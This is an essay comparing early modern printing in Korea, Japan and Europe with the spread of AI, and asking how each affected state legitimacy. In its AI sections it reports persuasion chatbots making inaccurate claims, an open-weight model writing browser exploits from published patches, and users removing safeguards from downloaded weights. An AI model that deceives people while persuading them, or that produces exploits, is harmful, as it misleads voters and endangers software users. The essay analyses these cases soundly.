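Korea's elite worried about who could read. When King Sejong introduced a Korean alphabet in the 1440s, scholars objected that if reading became easy, nobody would spend years studying the classics that government depended on. According to Hippe, a later king temporarily banned the alphabet after somebody used it to criticise him.

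Korea helps separate the effect of movable type from that of divided jurisdiction, because it had the type but no foreign press supplying its dissidents. The Korean state held, which counts against the idea that type itself destabilizes states. Korea's alphabet made less difference than one might expect, since printers needed a separate piece of type for each syllable and still set most books in Chinese characters.

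Events in Korea in 1577 suggest that the printer's motive mattered more than his equipment. The court had long circulated a handwritten gazette among officials, in hard-to-read shorthand. That August a few private citizens in Seoul got permission from two government offices to print it with wooden type and sell it. Kim (2008), in *Considering a Few Issues on 'Chobo'*, thinks the printed version may have been the world's first commercial daily newspaper printed with type. After about three months the king closed it, saying it could leak state secrets, and exiled some thirty people. When Koreans did print with type for profit, they chose news, as a European printer with wages to pay might have done, and the king was able to stop them.

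In Korea, Confucian academies, Buddhist monasteries and elite families printed books as well as the government, though not for profit, according to a paper in the Russian conference volume *Доклады Международного конгресса ИИСАА. Т. 1* (2020). Hippe therefore goes too far in calling Korean printing a government monopoly. Commercial woodblock editions appeared only in the nineteenth century, which the paper attributes to the small number of readers. Korea, like the early Ottoman Empire, may have been calm partly because few people bought books.

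### Japan: a large trade and a long peace

Tokugawa Japan had a large book trade and still held together. From 1603 to 1868 the shoguns, hereditary military rulers from the Tokugawa family, governed in the name of an emperor who had almost no power. Kyoto had over a hundred publisher-booksellers by the 1630s, according to the online encyclopedia Samurai Archives, and a trade catalogue of 1692 listed more than 7,000 titles. In a review of a book on Japanese print, Screech (2006) notes that the country was largely at peace, apart from some peasant risings and the very occasional attempted coup.

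Technique explains little here, since the peace survived the printers' return from type to woodblocks.

The shoguns' controls resembled those of the English crown before 1641. From 1722 a publisher had to apply to officers of his own guild before carving the blocks for a new book, according to Samurai Archives. *Publishing Networks in Edo Japan* (Kobayashi, 2015) explains that a set of blocks carried the right to publish the text, and owners could sell or share it. A publisher therefore had valuable property to lose, much like a London stationer with a title in the register.

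The law of 1722 banned erotic books, gossip, current events and anything about the Tokugawa family, and required publishers to name everyone responsible. Publishers of erotica responded by leaving the names out. An 84-volume illustrated life of Hideyoshi, whose heirs the first Tokugawa shogun had destroyed, came out between 1797 and 1802 with the names changed. It started a fashion for books about him, and the government did not ban it until 1804. Princeton University's *Banned Books (1660-1868)* also describes a raid in 1842 in which officials burned illegal books together with their blocks. In Neo-Confucian thinking, life under a virtuous ruler was uneventful, so news of a disaster implied criticism. Officials banned an illustrated account of the typhoon of 1856 as soon as it appeared.

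Political scandal circulated in manuscript rather than in print. In 1771 the Kyoto booksellers' guild printed a list of such works and warned its members not to handle them, but Kornicki finds that shops kept selling them. The storyteller Baba Bunkō wrote about life in the shogun's castle, and the government executed him in 1758 even though his work had never been printed. Most authors were more careful. *Edo no Shuppan Tosei* (Sato 2017) shows that popular novelists regulated themselves under rules that eventually covered even a book's historical setting and binding.

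More than two hundred lords governed their own domains in Japan. But most commercial publishers worked in Kyoto, Osaka and Edo (now Tokyo), which the shogun ruled directly, and no foreign printers supplied Japanese readers. Japan's government was therefore divided somewhat like Germany's, but its presses were less scattered. This supports a narrower version of the argument about jurisdiction, in which the location of the presses matters more than the number of governments.

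The agent in this case was the emperor, who appointed each shogun. The shoguns kept his court short of money and under close watch. As long as this kept him under control, his prestige supported their rule.

### Few cases and known endings

The sixteen periods are not independent tests, because they come from only seven case histories, and Luther's success in Germany helped to cause the conflicts in France, the Netherlands and England. Four yes-or-no explanations can combine in sixteen ways, and most of those combinations never occur in these cases. Korea and Japan help, but for most of their history they held, as nearly every explanation predicts, so they do little to show which explanation is right.

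Hindsight affects the classifications too, especially whether we judge that print helped or harmed the legitimating agent. In 1515, anyone classifying Germany would have said that print helped, because the Church was the printers' best customer. The table omits France between 1598 and 1667 because it is hard to classify. The Fronde was a civil war with many pamphlets, yet the crown came out of it stronger.

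Pamphlets can also be a symptom of a state's failure. In England they surged after Charles I had lost to the Scots, and in France the government invited the pamphlets of 1788. A religious split doesn't need a press, either. Hippe contrasts Luther with Jan Hus, a Bohemian preacher whose writings the Church could still burn because so few copies existed. But Hus's followers, who began a generation before Gutenberg's press, defeated several crusading armies and kept their own form of worship for about two centuries.

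Whether a state counts as having held also depends on the end date chosen. In 1850, Tokugawa Japan would have been one of the best examples of a state that remained stable alongside a large book trade. Three years later, an American naval expedition arrived and demanded that Japan open its ports, and the treaties that followed discredited the shogun. In January 1868, an alliance of western lords defeated the shogun's army in the emperor's name. By the end of the civil war that followed, the Tokugawa government was gone.

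Print had a part in this. In 1827 Rai San'yō brought out *Nihon gaishi*, a history of how warriors had taken power from the emperors, and it became a best-seller. Keirstead's *San'yo, Bakin, and the Reanimation of Japan's Past* describes how later generations credited it with turning the nation's sympathies from the shoguns to the emperor. Ōshio Heihachirō, who led a rising in Osaka in 1837, named it as an inspiration. Yoshida Shōin, whose pupils helped to overthrow the shogunate, read its closing lines as a warning to those in power. *Nihon gaishi goes global* (2021) says only that people sometimes credit the book as a possible inspiration.

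That is thin evidence of influence, but it meets the test that people at the time read and used the material, so with an end date of 1868 Japan counts as fractured. The way Japan broke also fits the revised argument about agents, because print had raised the standing of the emperor, who was no longer under the shogun's control.

The verdict changes again if the end date is 1905. By then the emperor's new government had a national army and had beaten Russia, and the book that had supposedly helped bring down the old regime was on the school syllabus. The writer Nakamura Shin'ichirō recalled that when he was struggling with a passage of it as a schoolboy in the early twentieth century, his grandmother, who could not read, began to recite it from memory.

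## How far the spread of AI resembles the spread of printing

Fifty years after Gutenberg began printing, about one in nine of the European cities on Dittmar's list had a press. Less than four years after releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, OpenAI announced that its models had more than a billion active users, CTV News reported. ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that writes replies to what the user types. It runs on a large language model, which engineers build by training a program to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, then adjusting it to follow instructions. Similar systems now produce pictures, songs and working software, and some, called agents, carry out multi-step tasks on a computer.

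| | European printing by about 1500 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of starting | Four to ten years of a craftsman's wages for a press | Probably hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model |
| Speed of adoption | Presses in 205 cities after fifty years | Nearly one in five working-age people after less than four years |
| Producers | Many small firms | A few companies at the top and a wider field behind them |
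| Copying | A rival shop had to set the text again | Anyone can download an open-weight model |
| What became cheap | Copies of a text | New texts, expertise, persuasion and some kinds of action |

### A thousand copies or a thousand texts

Printing and AI both have a high fixed cost and a low cost per use. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimates that GPT-4 cost about $40 million to train and that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If that growth continued, training a leading model in 2026 would cost about $550 million.

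A printer, however, had to pay the fixed cost again for every new text. Suppose, as before, that preparing a text costs 100 coins and each copy costs 1. A thousand copies of one pamphlet then cost 1,100 coins, but a thousand different pamphlets, printed once each, cost 101,000. The owner of a language model pays for training once, and after that each new text costs only the computing needed to write it.

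This removes one of the main pressures on early printers, who needed hundreds of buyers for the same text and so, on Anderson's account, settled on a few standard languages. A model can write for a single reader, in that reader's dialect. (Readers may still get rather similar answers, because most of them use the same few models.)

A book also costs nothing to reread, whereas somebody pays for computing each time a model answers. Competition keeps that price down. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) finds that the best open-weight model scored three points below the leading closed model on one index and cost 60 per cent as much. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but the scores come from an independent testing firm.

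### A billion users, unevenly spread

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who have used a generative AI product. It bases the estimates on anonymous data from its own software, adjusted for differences in devices, internet access and population. The figures below up to March 2026 come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and those for the second quarter come from a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

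| Share using generative AI | Second half of 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Singapore | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

The United Arab Emirates leads the ranking, with more than 70 per cent.

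The world figure for the second quarter amounts to roughly a billion people. Sacra, an investment research firm, quotes an OpenAI product lead as saying in November 2026 that ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion weekly users. The two numbers are compatible, since OpenAI's is several months newer and includes people outside Microsoft's age range. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) warns that Microsoft has little data for Russia, Iran and parts of China, and that its measure leaves out AI built into other software. The measure also does not capture how much people use these products, so somebody who asked a chatbot for one recipe in three months counts the same as a programmer who works with one all day.

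AI use grew by about a quarter in both the North and the South between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, so people in the North were still about 1.8 times as likely to use it. Microsoft describes the gap as widening, and it did widen in percentage points, from 9.8 to 12.6. About two-thirds of people in the South have internet access, and fewer than half have basic digital skills.

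Language matters, as it did when German printers turned from Latin to the vernacular. Between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 43 per cent in South Korea and 34 per cent in Japan. Microsoft attributes these rises partly to models that handle Korean and Japanese better. The timing fits, but use also rose by 36 per cent in Thailand, and Thai is not among the fourteen languages in the test Microsoft cites as evidence of the improvement.

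### Three months behind, or ten

Production of the best AI models is far more concentrated than early printing was. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, counts four substantial providers of closed models, which customers can use only through a company's servers. Many more firms publish open-weight models, but users concentrate on a few of those too.

How quickly a new ability reaches everybody depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this lag in days. On 3 December 2026, the highest-scoring closed model available to the public, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on an index that combines many tests. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. A closed model had reached that score 93 days earlier, so the lag was 93 days. It had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came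 out on 4 November, and it will grow by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measures mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index of general ability. On hacking tasks, Barry finds a lag of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and a British government institute estimates four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* analysed seventeen tests and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers had tuned their models to the public tests. Raschka points out that the companies may also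 have stronger unreleased models.

Even ten months is very short compared with printing, where ninety years passed between Gutenberg's first work with type and the first published instructions for casting it. But downloading a model does not teach anyone how to build one. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included a full account of the training data. Someone who downloads a model is a little like a Chinese publisher who has bought carved blocks but employs no carver, though the downloader can train the model further for new purposes.

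### Easier and harder to control than a press

A company that hosts a model can inspect a request before the model answers, refuse it, keep a record of it, close the customer's account or change the model for everyone overnight. No early modern government had such powers over print. The French crown had to supervise about 310 licensed printers and could do little about who read a book once it was sold. To restrict the leading closed models, a government would have to deal with only about four companies, though it might have no authority over those based abroad.

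Once a company publishes a model's weights, it loses all these powers. It cannot recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests. They can also get the weights from another country, as French readers got books from Neuchâtel. A downloaded model is only a file, so it is easier to hide than an illegal printer's press, type and paper deliveries, which a neighbour might recognise.

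Running the largest models is harder than copying them. The model Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which are numbers set during training. At one byte each, they need 1.1 terabytes of memory, nearly seventy times as much as a laptop with 16 gigabytes. Most people who want to use such a model will therefore rent it from a firm with suitable machines, and officials can find that firm. Small models can run on the user's own device, which leaves officials no such firm to find. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is on the phone. Mozilla also reports that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against one.

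### Ninety thousand songs a day

Music shows that people may consume very little of what is cheap to produce. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that the streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days. In April it was receiving about 75,000, up from 10,000 little more than a year earlier, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026). Yet these tracks account for 1 to 3 per cent of streams.

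In 2025 up to 85 per cent of the streams of AI tracks on Deezer were fraudulent, generated to collect royalties rather than by people listening. If that rate still holds, real listening to AI tracks accounts for as little as 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams on the platform.

Deezer's policy is partly responsible, because it leaves the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and playlists. New songs of any kind also compete with decades of older music. Quality seems to matter less, since 97 per cent of the 9,000 people surveyed in eight countries failed a blind test that asked them to tell two AI songs from a human one. The Star reports that AI bands have had millions of streams on Spotify without telling listeners how they made the music.

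Early printers also had trouble finding buyers, as Müteferrika's unsold dictionaries show. But a printer who misjudged his readers had already paid for the paper and might go bankrupt. Someone who uploads a thousand songs that nobody plays loses almost nothing and can upload a thousand more. When works are so cheap to produce, whoever decides what people see or hear first has more power, and on Deezer that is the company.

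### Chatbots and voters

AI can now produce political arguments as easily as songs, and experiments show that these arguments can change minds when people engage with them. In the largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), researchers recruited 76,977 British adults and used 19 models to argue about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 and discussed it with a chatbot trying to persuade them. The researchers then compared their final ratings with those of people no chatbot had tried to persuade.

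Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more effective, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 per cent more effective. Using personal information about the participant added less than one point on average. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. A chatbot that combined the best methods moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30 per cent of its claims were inaccurate, and in general the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less truthful.

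Salvi and colleagues (2025) got a different result on personal information in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given its opponent's age, sex, education, politics and a few other details, the odds that the opponent would agree with it more after the debate were 81 per cent higher than with a human debater. Without those details, it had no clear advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues' finding deserves more weight because it covers far more people and many models. However, Hackenburg's team compared models with and without the information, while Salvi's team mainly compared GPT-4 with human debaters.

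Opinions about candidates seem harder to move than opinions about issues. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots before elections in the United States (about 2,300 participants), Canada (about 1,500) and Poland (about 2,100). A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Americans may have moved less because they had been hearing about Donald Trump for years. In all three countries, the chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

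These participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot for money, but a campaign cannot count on voters agreeing to talk to one. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) took this into account in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*. In two experiments with 10,417 people, they found that chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. Including the cost of getting voters' attention, they estimated that a chatbot campaign would spend $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for ordinary methods. But they judged that ordinary campaigns were much easier to expand, because advertisers can show a message to people who never asked for it.

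A chatbot is more like a Reformation preacher than a pamphlet because it can answer objections immediately. But the preacher already had a congregation whose members knew one another and could march to the town hall together, while a person persuaded by a chatbot was usually alone at the time.

### Is a language model like a printing press?

Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* in February 2023 that AI might change human thinking more than anything since printing, but in the opposite direction. They argued that printing multiplied human ideas, while AI distils them into answers whose origins nobody can trace.

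Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans (2025) make the fullest case for the comparison in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They argue that large models, which are trained on what people have written, should be seen primarily as a way for other people to use that knowledge, not as intelligent agents. This puts them in the same class as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a government form reduces a complicated household to a few categories. Both are useful even though they lose most of the detail. On this view, the important questions about AI are the familiar ones about who gains power, who loses it, and what rules and institutions people need to invent, as they invented libel laws and editors for print.

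The historian Yuval Noah Harari rejects the comparison between AI and printing in *Nexus* (2024). He argues that AI is an agent rather than a tool because it can make decisions and produce ideas by itself, whereas a press could not write a book or decide which one to print.

Recent evidence about agents supports part of Harari's case. On GitHub, where programmers share code, the number of accepted changes associated with AI agents rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026, by Microsoft's count. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a more worrying example. The makers of the Firefox browser publish repairs to security flaws before users receive the update. GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, used such repairs to identify the flaws and write working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 apiece. A printed manual could have explained how to do this,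 but a skilled person would still have had to do the work.

That does not refute Farrell and colleagues, because human programmers had written the repairs that GLM 5.3 worked from, and because other items on their list act as well as provide information. A tax office, for example, records what a household owes, sends the bill, and can take the furniture if nobody pays.

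## What the printing record suggests for states absorbing AI

Governments can't collect taxes from everyone by force, so they rely on most people paying because they accept the government's right to tax them. In a modern democracy, several institutions support that belief. Elections give ministers a claim to office, and courts check that officials keep to the law. Expert agencies and universities supply the evidence behind many decisions, and journalists report on all of these institutions.

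Chinese emperors ran their own examinations, but democracies keep most of these bodies at some distance from the government. In the printing cases, an independent agent was most dangerous to a ruler who was also short of money and soldiers. Democracies accept that danger because voters can replace a prime minister without bringing down the state. England after 1695 suggests that a state with elections can withstand a great deal of hostile print. France is a counterexample, because the nearly bankrupt crown called an elected assembly in 1789 with no agreement on how it should vote, and the old order collapsed within months.

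Public confidence in several of these bodies is low. The polling firm Gallup found that 35 per cent of Americans had confidence in their courts in 2024, down from 59 per cent in 2020. Trust in the news media reached a record low of 28 per cent in 2025. Confidence in higher education fell from 57 per cent in 2015 to 36 per cent in 2023, then rose to 42 per cent in 2025. Confidence in higher education reached that low within a year of ChatGPT's release, too soon for AI to be much of the cause. Polls like these also measure approval rather than obedience, and people who think the courts are biased usually still comply with their rulings.

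AI could affect these bodies in opposite ways, depending on why people accept them. In slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan asks whether legitimacy comes from procedures or from competence. Expert agencies rely heavily on competence, and AI has obvious uses there. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) gives the example of the American tax authority, which has a high audit rate for people who claim a tax credit for low earners, partly because their returns are simple enough for basic software to handle. A more capable system could also examine the complicated returns of the rich.

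Better information helps only if somebody acts on it. Bullock and colleagues cite a field trial in which a model correctly identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the tax department was slow and inconsistent in following up. Printed classics helped the Song state because it already held examinations and had posts to fill.

The evidence on elections and the press is more mixed. Chatbots can change voters' minds, but only if the voters talk to them, and platforms can make mass-produced articles hard to find, as Deezer does with songs. Platforms can also help readers judge what they see. On the social network X, users can attach corrections to misleading posts, and the system gives more weight to a correction that people on different political sides support.

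### When writing a paper was hard work

Some institutions have kept their workload manageable because applying to them took effort. Let B be the value of success to an applicant, p the chance of it and c the cost of applying. Applying is worthwhile if

pB > c

Suppose, for illustration, that publication is worth 200 hours of work to a researcher. If a paper takes 100 hours to write, it is worth writing only if it has a better than even chance of acceptance. If AI cuts the work to 10 hours, anything better than a 5 per cent chance is enough. Reviewing each paper may take as long as before, so the review queue grows, and many of the extra papers are weak.

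STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI now lets people solve important problems without understanding them. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list shows 1,665, or about 17 for each of the 99 committee members, up from 8. Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

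Some of the new papers are good. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, observes that AI is increasingly doing almost all the work on papers comparable to those major conferences publish. STOC therefore allows AI but limits each author to five papers. Submissions are public and must carry their authors' names, and authors must record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, an author has to appear on screen, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, and watching them all would take nearly 700 hours.

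The video restores some of the effort that AI removed, mostly for people who do not understand their own papers. Similarly, the Song examinations survived a large increase in candidates because, although books made it cheaper to prepare, each candidate still had to write his own answers on the day. But applicants can learn to beat such a test. In the late Ming, candidates studied published model essays so closely that examiners ended up judging by the publishers' standards.

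Song clerks hid candidates' names from examiners, but STOC now shows reviewers the authors' names so that authors stand behind their work and conflicts of interest are easier to avoid. A famous name may therefore help a weak paper, as a good reputation helped a candidate under the Tang. ICLR favours insiders more openly. It allows most authors to submit up to 20 papers, but anyone who has never published at a major conference in the field may submit only one. This limit protects established researchers, much as the Stationers' Company protected its members, although it is meant to save reviewers' time.

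Other research bodies have adopted cruder solutions or are still looking for one. SocArXiv, an online archive for social science, stopped accepting most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), says this was partly to ease the load on moderators. NeurIPS (2026), another machine-learning conference, concluded that it could not rely on authors to declare how they had used AI, and began asking some for evidence of how they had produced their work.

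### Flaws in software

Software maintainers cannot reject a report of a security flaw just because it is badly explained, since an attacker can use the flaw if it is real. AI makes flaws easier to find, and Bullock and colleagues mention an AI agent that discovered a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in widely used software. AI can also help turn flaws into attacks, as GLM 5.3 did with Firefox.

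Someone then has to check each report and write and test a fix, so reports can arrive faster than fixes. A large company can pay engineers to do this, but many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers.

The same AI can help a well-staffed organisation and overwhelm a poorly staffed one. Printing similarly helped the Song bureaucracy, while the Holy Roman Emperor had hardly any officials to respond to it. Administrative capacity did not always save a government, though. The French crown fell even though, by the 1780s, it had a list of every licensed printer and a staff of censors.

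### A third of lawsuits

Courts have less freedom than conferences to turn people away. Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection cases, filed in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties in 2026, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. Many of the people who filed these lawsuits might have sued anyway and written the papers themselves, so the figure does not show how many extra cases AI has caused. Stanford's own account is titled *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses, but Proving It Is Another Matter*.

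In Colorado's federal court, too, AI may be only one cause of a growing caseload. Focal News' *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026) reports that the court's chief magistrate judge predicts civil filings will double to 7,000 in 2026. The judge blames both AI-assisted suits by people without lawyers and a wave of petitions from detained immigrants.

Judges are losing patience with AI-generated filings. Three appeal judges in Florida rebuked a lawyer for using AI to produce "frivolous, scattershot arguments" (Wilkins, 2026, *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*). In October 2026, Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's appeal court warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" for such filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings*).

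Yet some of these filings come from people who could not have afforded a lawyer. A court that hears them may gain legitimacy, as long as the backlog doesn't grow until nobody gets a judgment. Access to a court can be valuable. German towns that had sued their rulers in the Imperial High Court were later less likely to lose their parliaments when armies arrived. But courts can also use public support against the state, as the French parlements did when they blocked the king's taxes.

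Judges could use AI to clear their backlogs. That would help if people value quick and accurate decisions, but it might do harm if they value a hearing before another person. The Catholic Church used printing to expand an existing practice when it had indulgence certificates produced in bulk. Luther objected to the indulgences themselves, but the size of the campaign helped make them easy to attack.

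### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments also depend on the companies that build the leading models. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers unsafe to rely on, and Anthropic sued.

The English crown's bargain with the Stationers' Company also involved a few producers with skills the government needed. But the crown gave the stationers their monopoly, whereas Anthropic's position comes from its models and its customers, and the Pentagon can take away only some of the customers. A company that hosts a model can also change it or refuse to run it, while a London printer lost control of a book once he had sold it.

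The biggest difference is that the stationers policed other printers for the crown, while Anthropic tried to limit what the government itself could do. Anthropic was more like a German parliament bargaining with a prince over taxes, except that nobody had elected or appointed it to represent them. The Pentagon could also buy from Anthropic's competitors, whereas a prince had only one parliament to deal with.

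A government that relies on a few producers risks having them turn against it, as France's licensed printers did when they sided with the parlements at the time the crown most needed them. But such reliance can also work for a long time. In England, the stationers remained useful to the crown for more than eighty years.

### Will slow governments lose?

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, expects slow governments to lose ground to organisations that adopt AI faster. His *AI and Leviathan* (2023) assumes that AI will be "at least as destabilizing as the printing press". One of his examples is the taxi trade, which cities used to regulate. In New York, ride-sharing apps cut taxis' share of trips from about 90 per cent to 10 per cent in five years, and private companies took over much of the rule-making.

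Hammond expects this to happen to many public services. In his forecast for 2032–35, AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, regulators cannot keep track of the economy, and people turn to private arbitrators and inspectors. He expects countries to eventually become police states, failed states or open societies with very capable digital governments. The complaints from judges in 2026 look like an early sign of the court problems he predicted.

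Hammond's historical precedent is weaker. Earlier in the series, he compares America with England before the civil war and dates the collapse of press controls to 1643. They had collapsed by 1641, after Charles I lost to the Scots, and Parliament brought licensing back in 1643.

Japan fits Hammond's argument better. The shoguns kept the peace for more than two centuries, until foreigners with better ships and guns arrived and discredited them. The Ottoman Empire is a counterexample. It was very late to print in Arabic script, but it lost provinces mainly to foreign armies or to rebels with foreign help. The Ottomans had been quick to adopt guns, which mattered more to their survival. Similarly, adopting AI slowly may harm a state more in defence or tax collection than in answering letters.

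### Between despotism and disorder

Hammond, writing later with Justin Bullock and Séb Krier, gave equal weight to the opposite danger. They borrow an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that free societies survive only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are about equally powerful. Bullock and colleagues apply this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system at least as good as the top tenth of skilled adults at a wide range of mental tasks. Governments could become despotic if they gain most from AGI, or too weak to keep order if private groups do.

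Their example of how enforcement might change is the 2022 recall of Tesla's self-driving software. The software had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through empty junctions instead of stopping. Police often let drivers off for this, but regulators could see that every car was doing it. If AI makes every small offence visible, rules that people tolerate because officials apply them loosely could become oppressive.

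In Germany, printing was followed by both division and stronger states within about a century. In the 1520s printers helped readers break with the Church, and the emperor could not stop them. After 1618 the princes gained taxes and soldiers while many parliaments disappeared, although war contributed far more to this than print did. In Song China, commercial printers sold books to ambitious families, who used them to compete for the emperor's posts. This is evidence against the idea that a government suffers when its subjects gain a new capability faster than it does.

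A theory that allows for both despotism and disorder is hard to test. Bullock and colleagues also credit printing with helping governments keep records, but they cite Dittmar's study, which measured the growth of cities. Their practical advice does not depend on the history. In *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, Bullock writes that adopting AI too slowly gives bad actors an advantage over governments, while adopting it too fast risks harmful surveillance.

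### Decades to adapt?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) think states will have more time than this suggests. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt them. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect the largest effects to take decades. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates their argument that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, which gives governments many chances to step in.

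The history of printing partly supports the view that AI's effects will arrive gradually. After licensing collapsed in 1641, England took 54 years to reach a lasting arrangement without it. But a technology that spreads slowly can still contribute to a sudden crisis. Gutenberg's press was almost seventy years old when Luther wrote his theses, and within eight years peasants were in revolt across much of southern and central Germany. By then the printers, pedlars and readers were in place. AI already has about a billion users, so a new capability can have effects quickly. The blog post *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, they would not necessarily resemble those of earlier technologies.

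*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), describes existing institutions as an important source of stability that also needs serious reform. STOC gives some grounds for optimism, since it changed its rules before the next deadline. But STOC needed only a committee vote and its steering body's approval, while a court may need new legislation.

### Governments that need fewer people

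*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) warns that governments could adapt to AI so well that they need their citizens less. States have needed citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and officials, and obey most laws without force. The paper argues that this dependence is much of the reason governments treat people decently. If AI does most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI businesses, much as some governments fund themselves with oil. The paper notes that these "rentier states" already have less reason to listen to their citizens.

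The revenue model from the Ottoman case shows why. Suppose that citizens owe all of a government's 100 coins of tax, and that losing legitimacy raises evasion from 10 to 50 per cent. Revenue falls from 90 to 50. Now suppose that citizens owe only 20, and a few large companies, which cannot hide their income, owe the other 80. Revenue falls from 98 to 90. Losing legitimacy used to cost the government 40 coins, and now it costs 8. (These numbers are also invented.)

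Customs revenue and French money let Charles II govern without Parliament. But William III had an expensive war to fight and needed Parliament to vote the taxes. AI might therefore free a government from depending on its citizens only if it increases revenue faster than the government increases its spending.

Evidence from China suggests that AI is already helping authoritarian governments keep control. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines local governments' purchases of facial-recognition systems. Officials bought more after local unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts went on to develop more products, including commercial ones. The data predate chatbots, and officials who bought the systems may also have tightened control in other ways.

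Language models could extend this control from faces to words. Elsewhere in his series, Hammond quotes Chinese rules for AI that prohibit "any content that subverts state power". The Qianlong emperor needed an army of scholars and local officials to hunt for forbidden books, whereas a model could check messages as people write them. But the Qing could not control what people printed in Shanghai's foreign settlements, and a government today may not be able to control a model downloaded from abroad.

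Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces. Automated forces would weaken that check. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, doubt that AGI can deliver a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, governments will still need people, and a ruler who assumes otherwise could make a serious mistake. When the Qing court abolished the examinations in 1905, it decided it no longer needed the men who had spent years preparing for them, and some of those men joined the army that mutinied in 1911.
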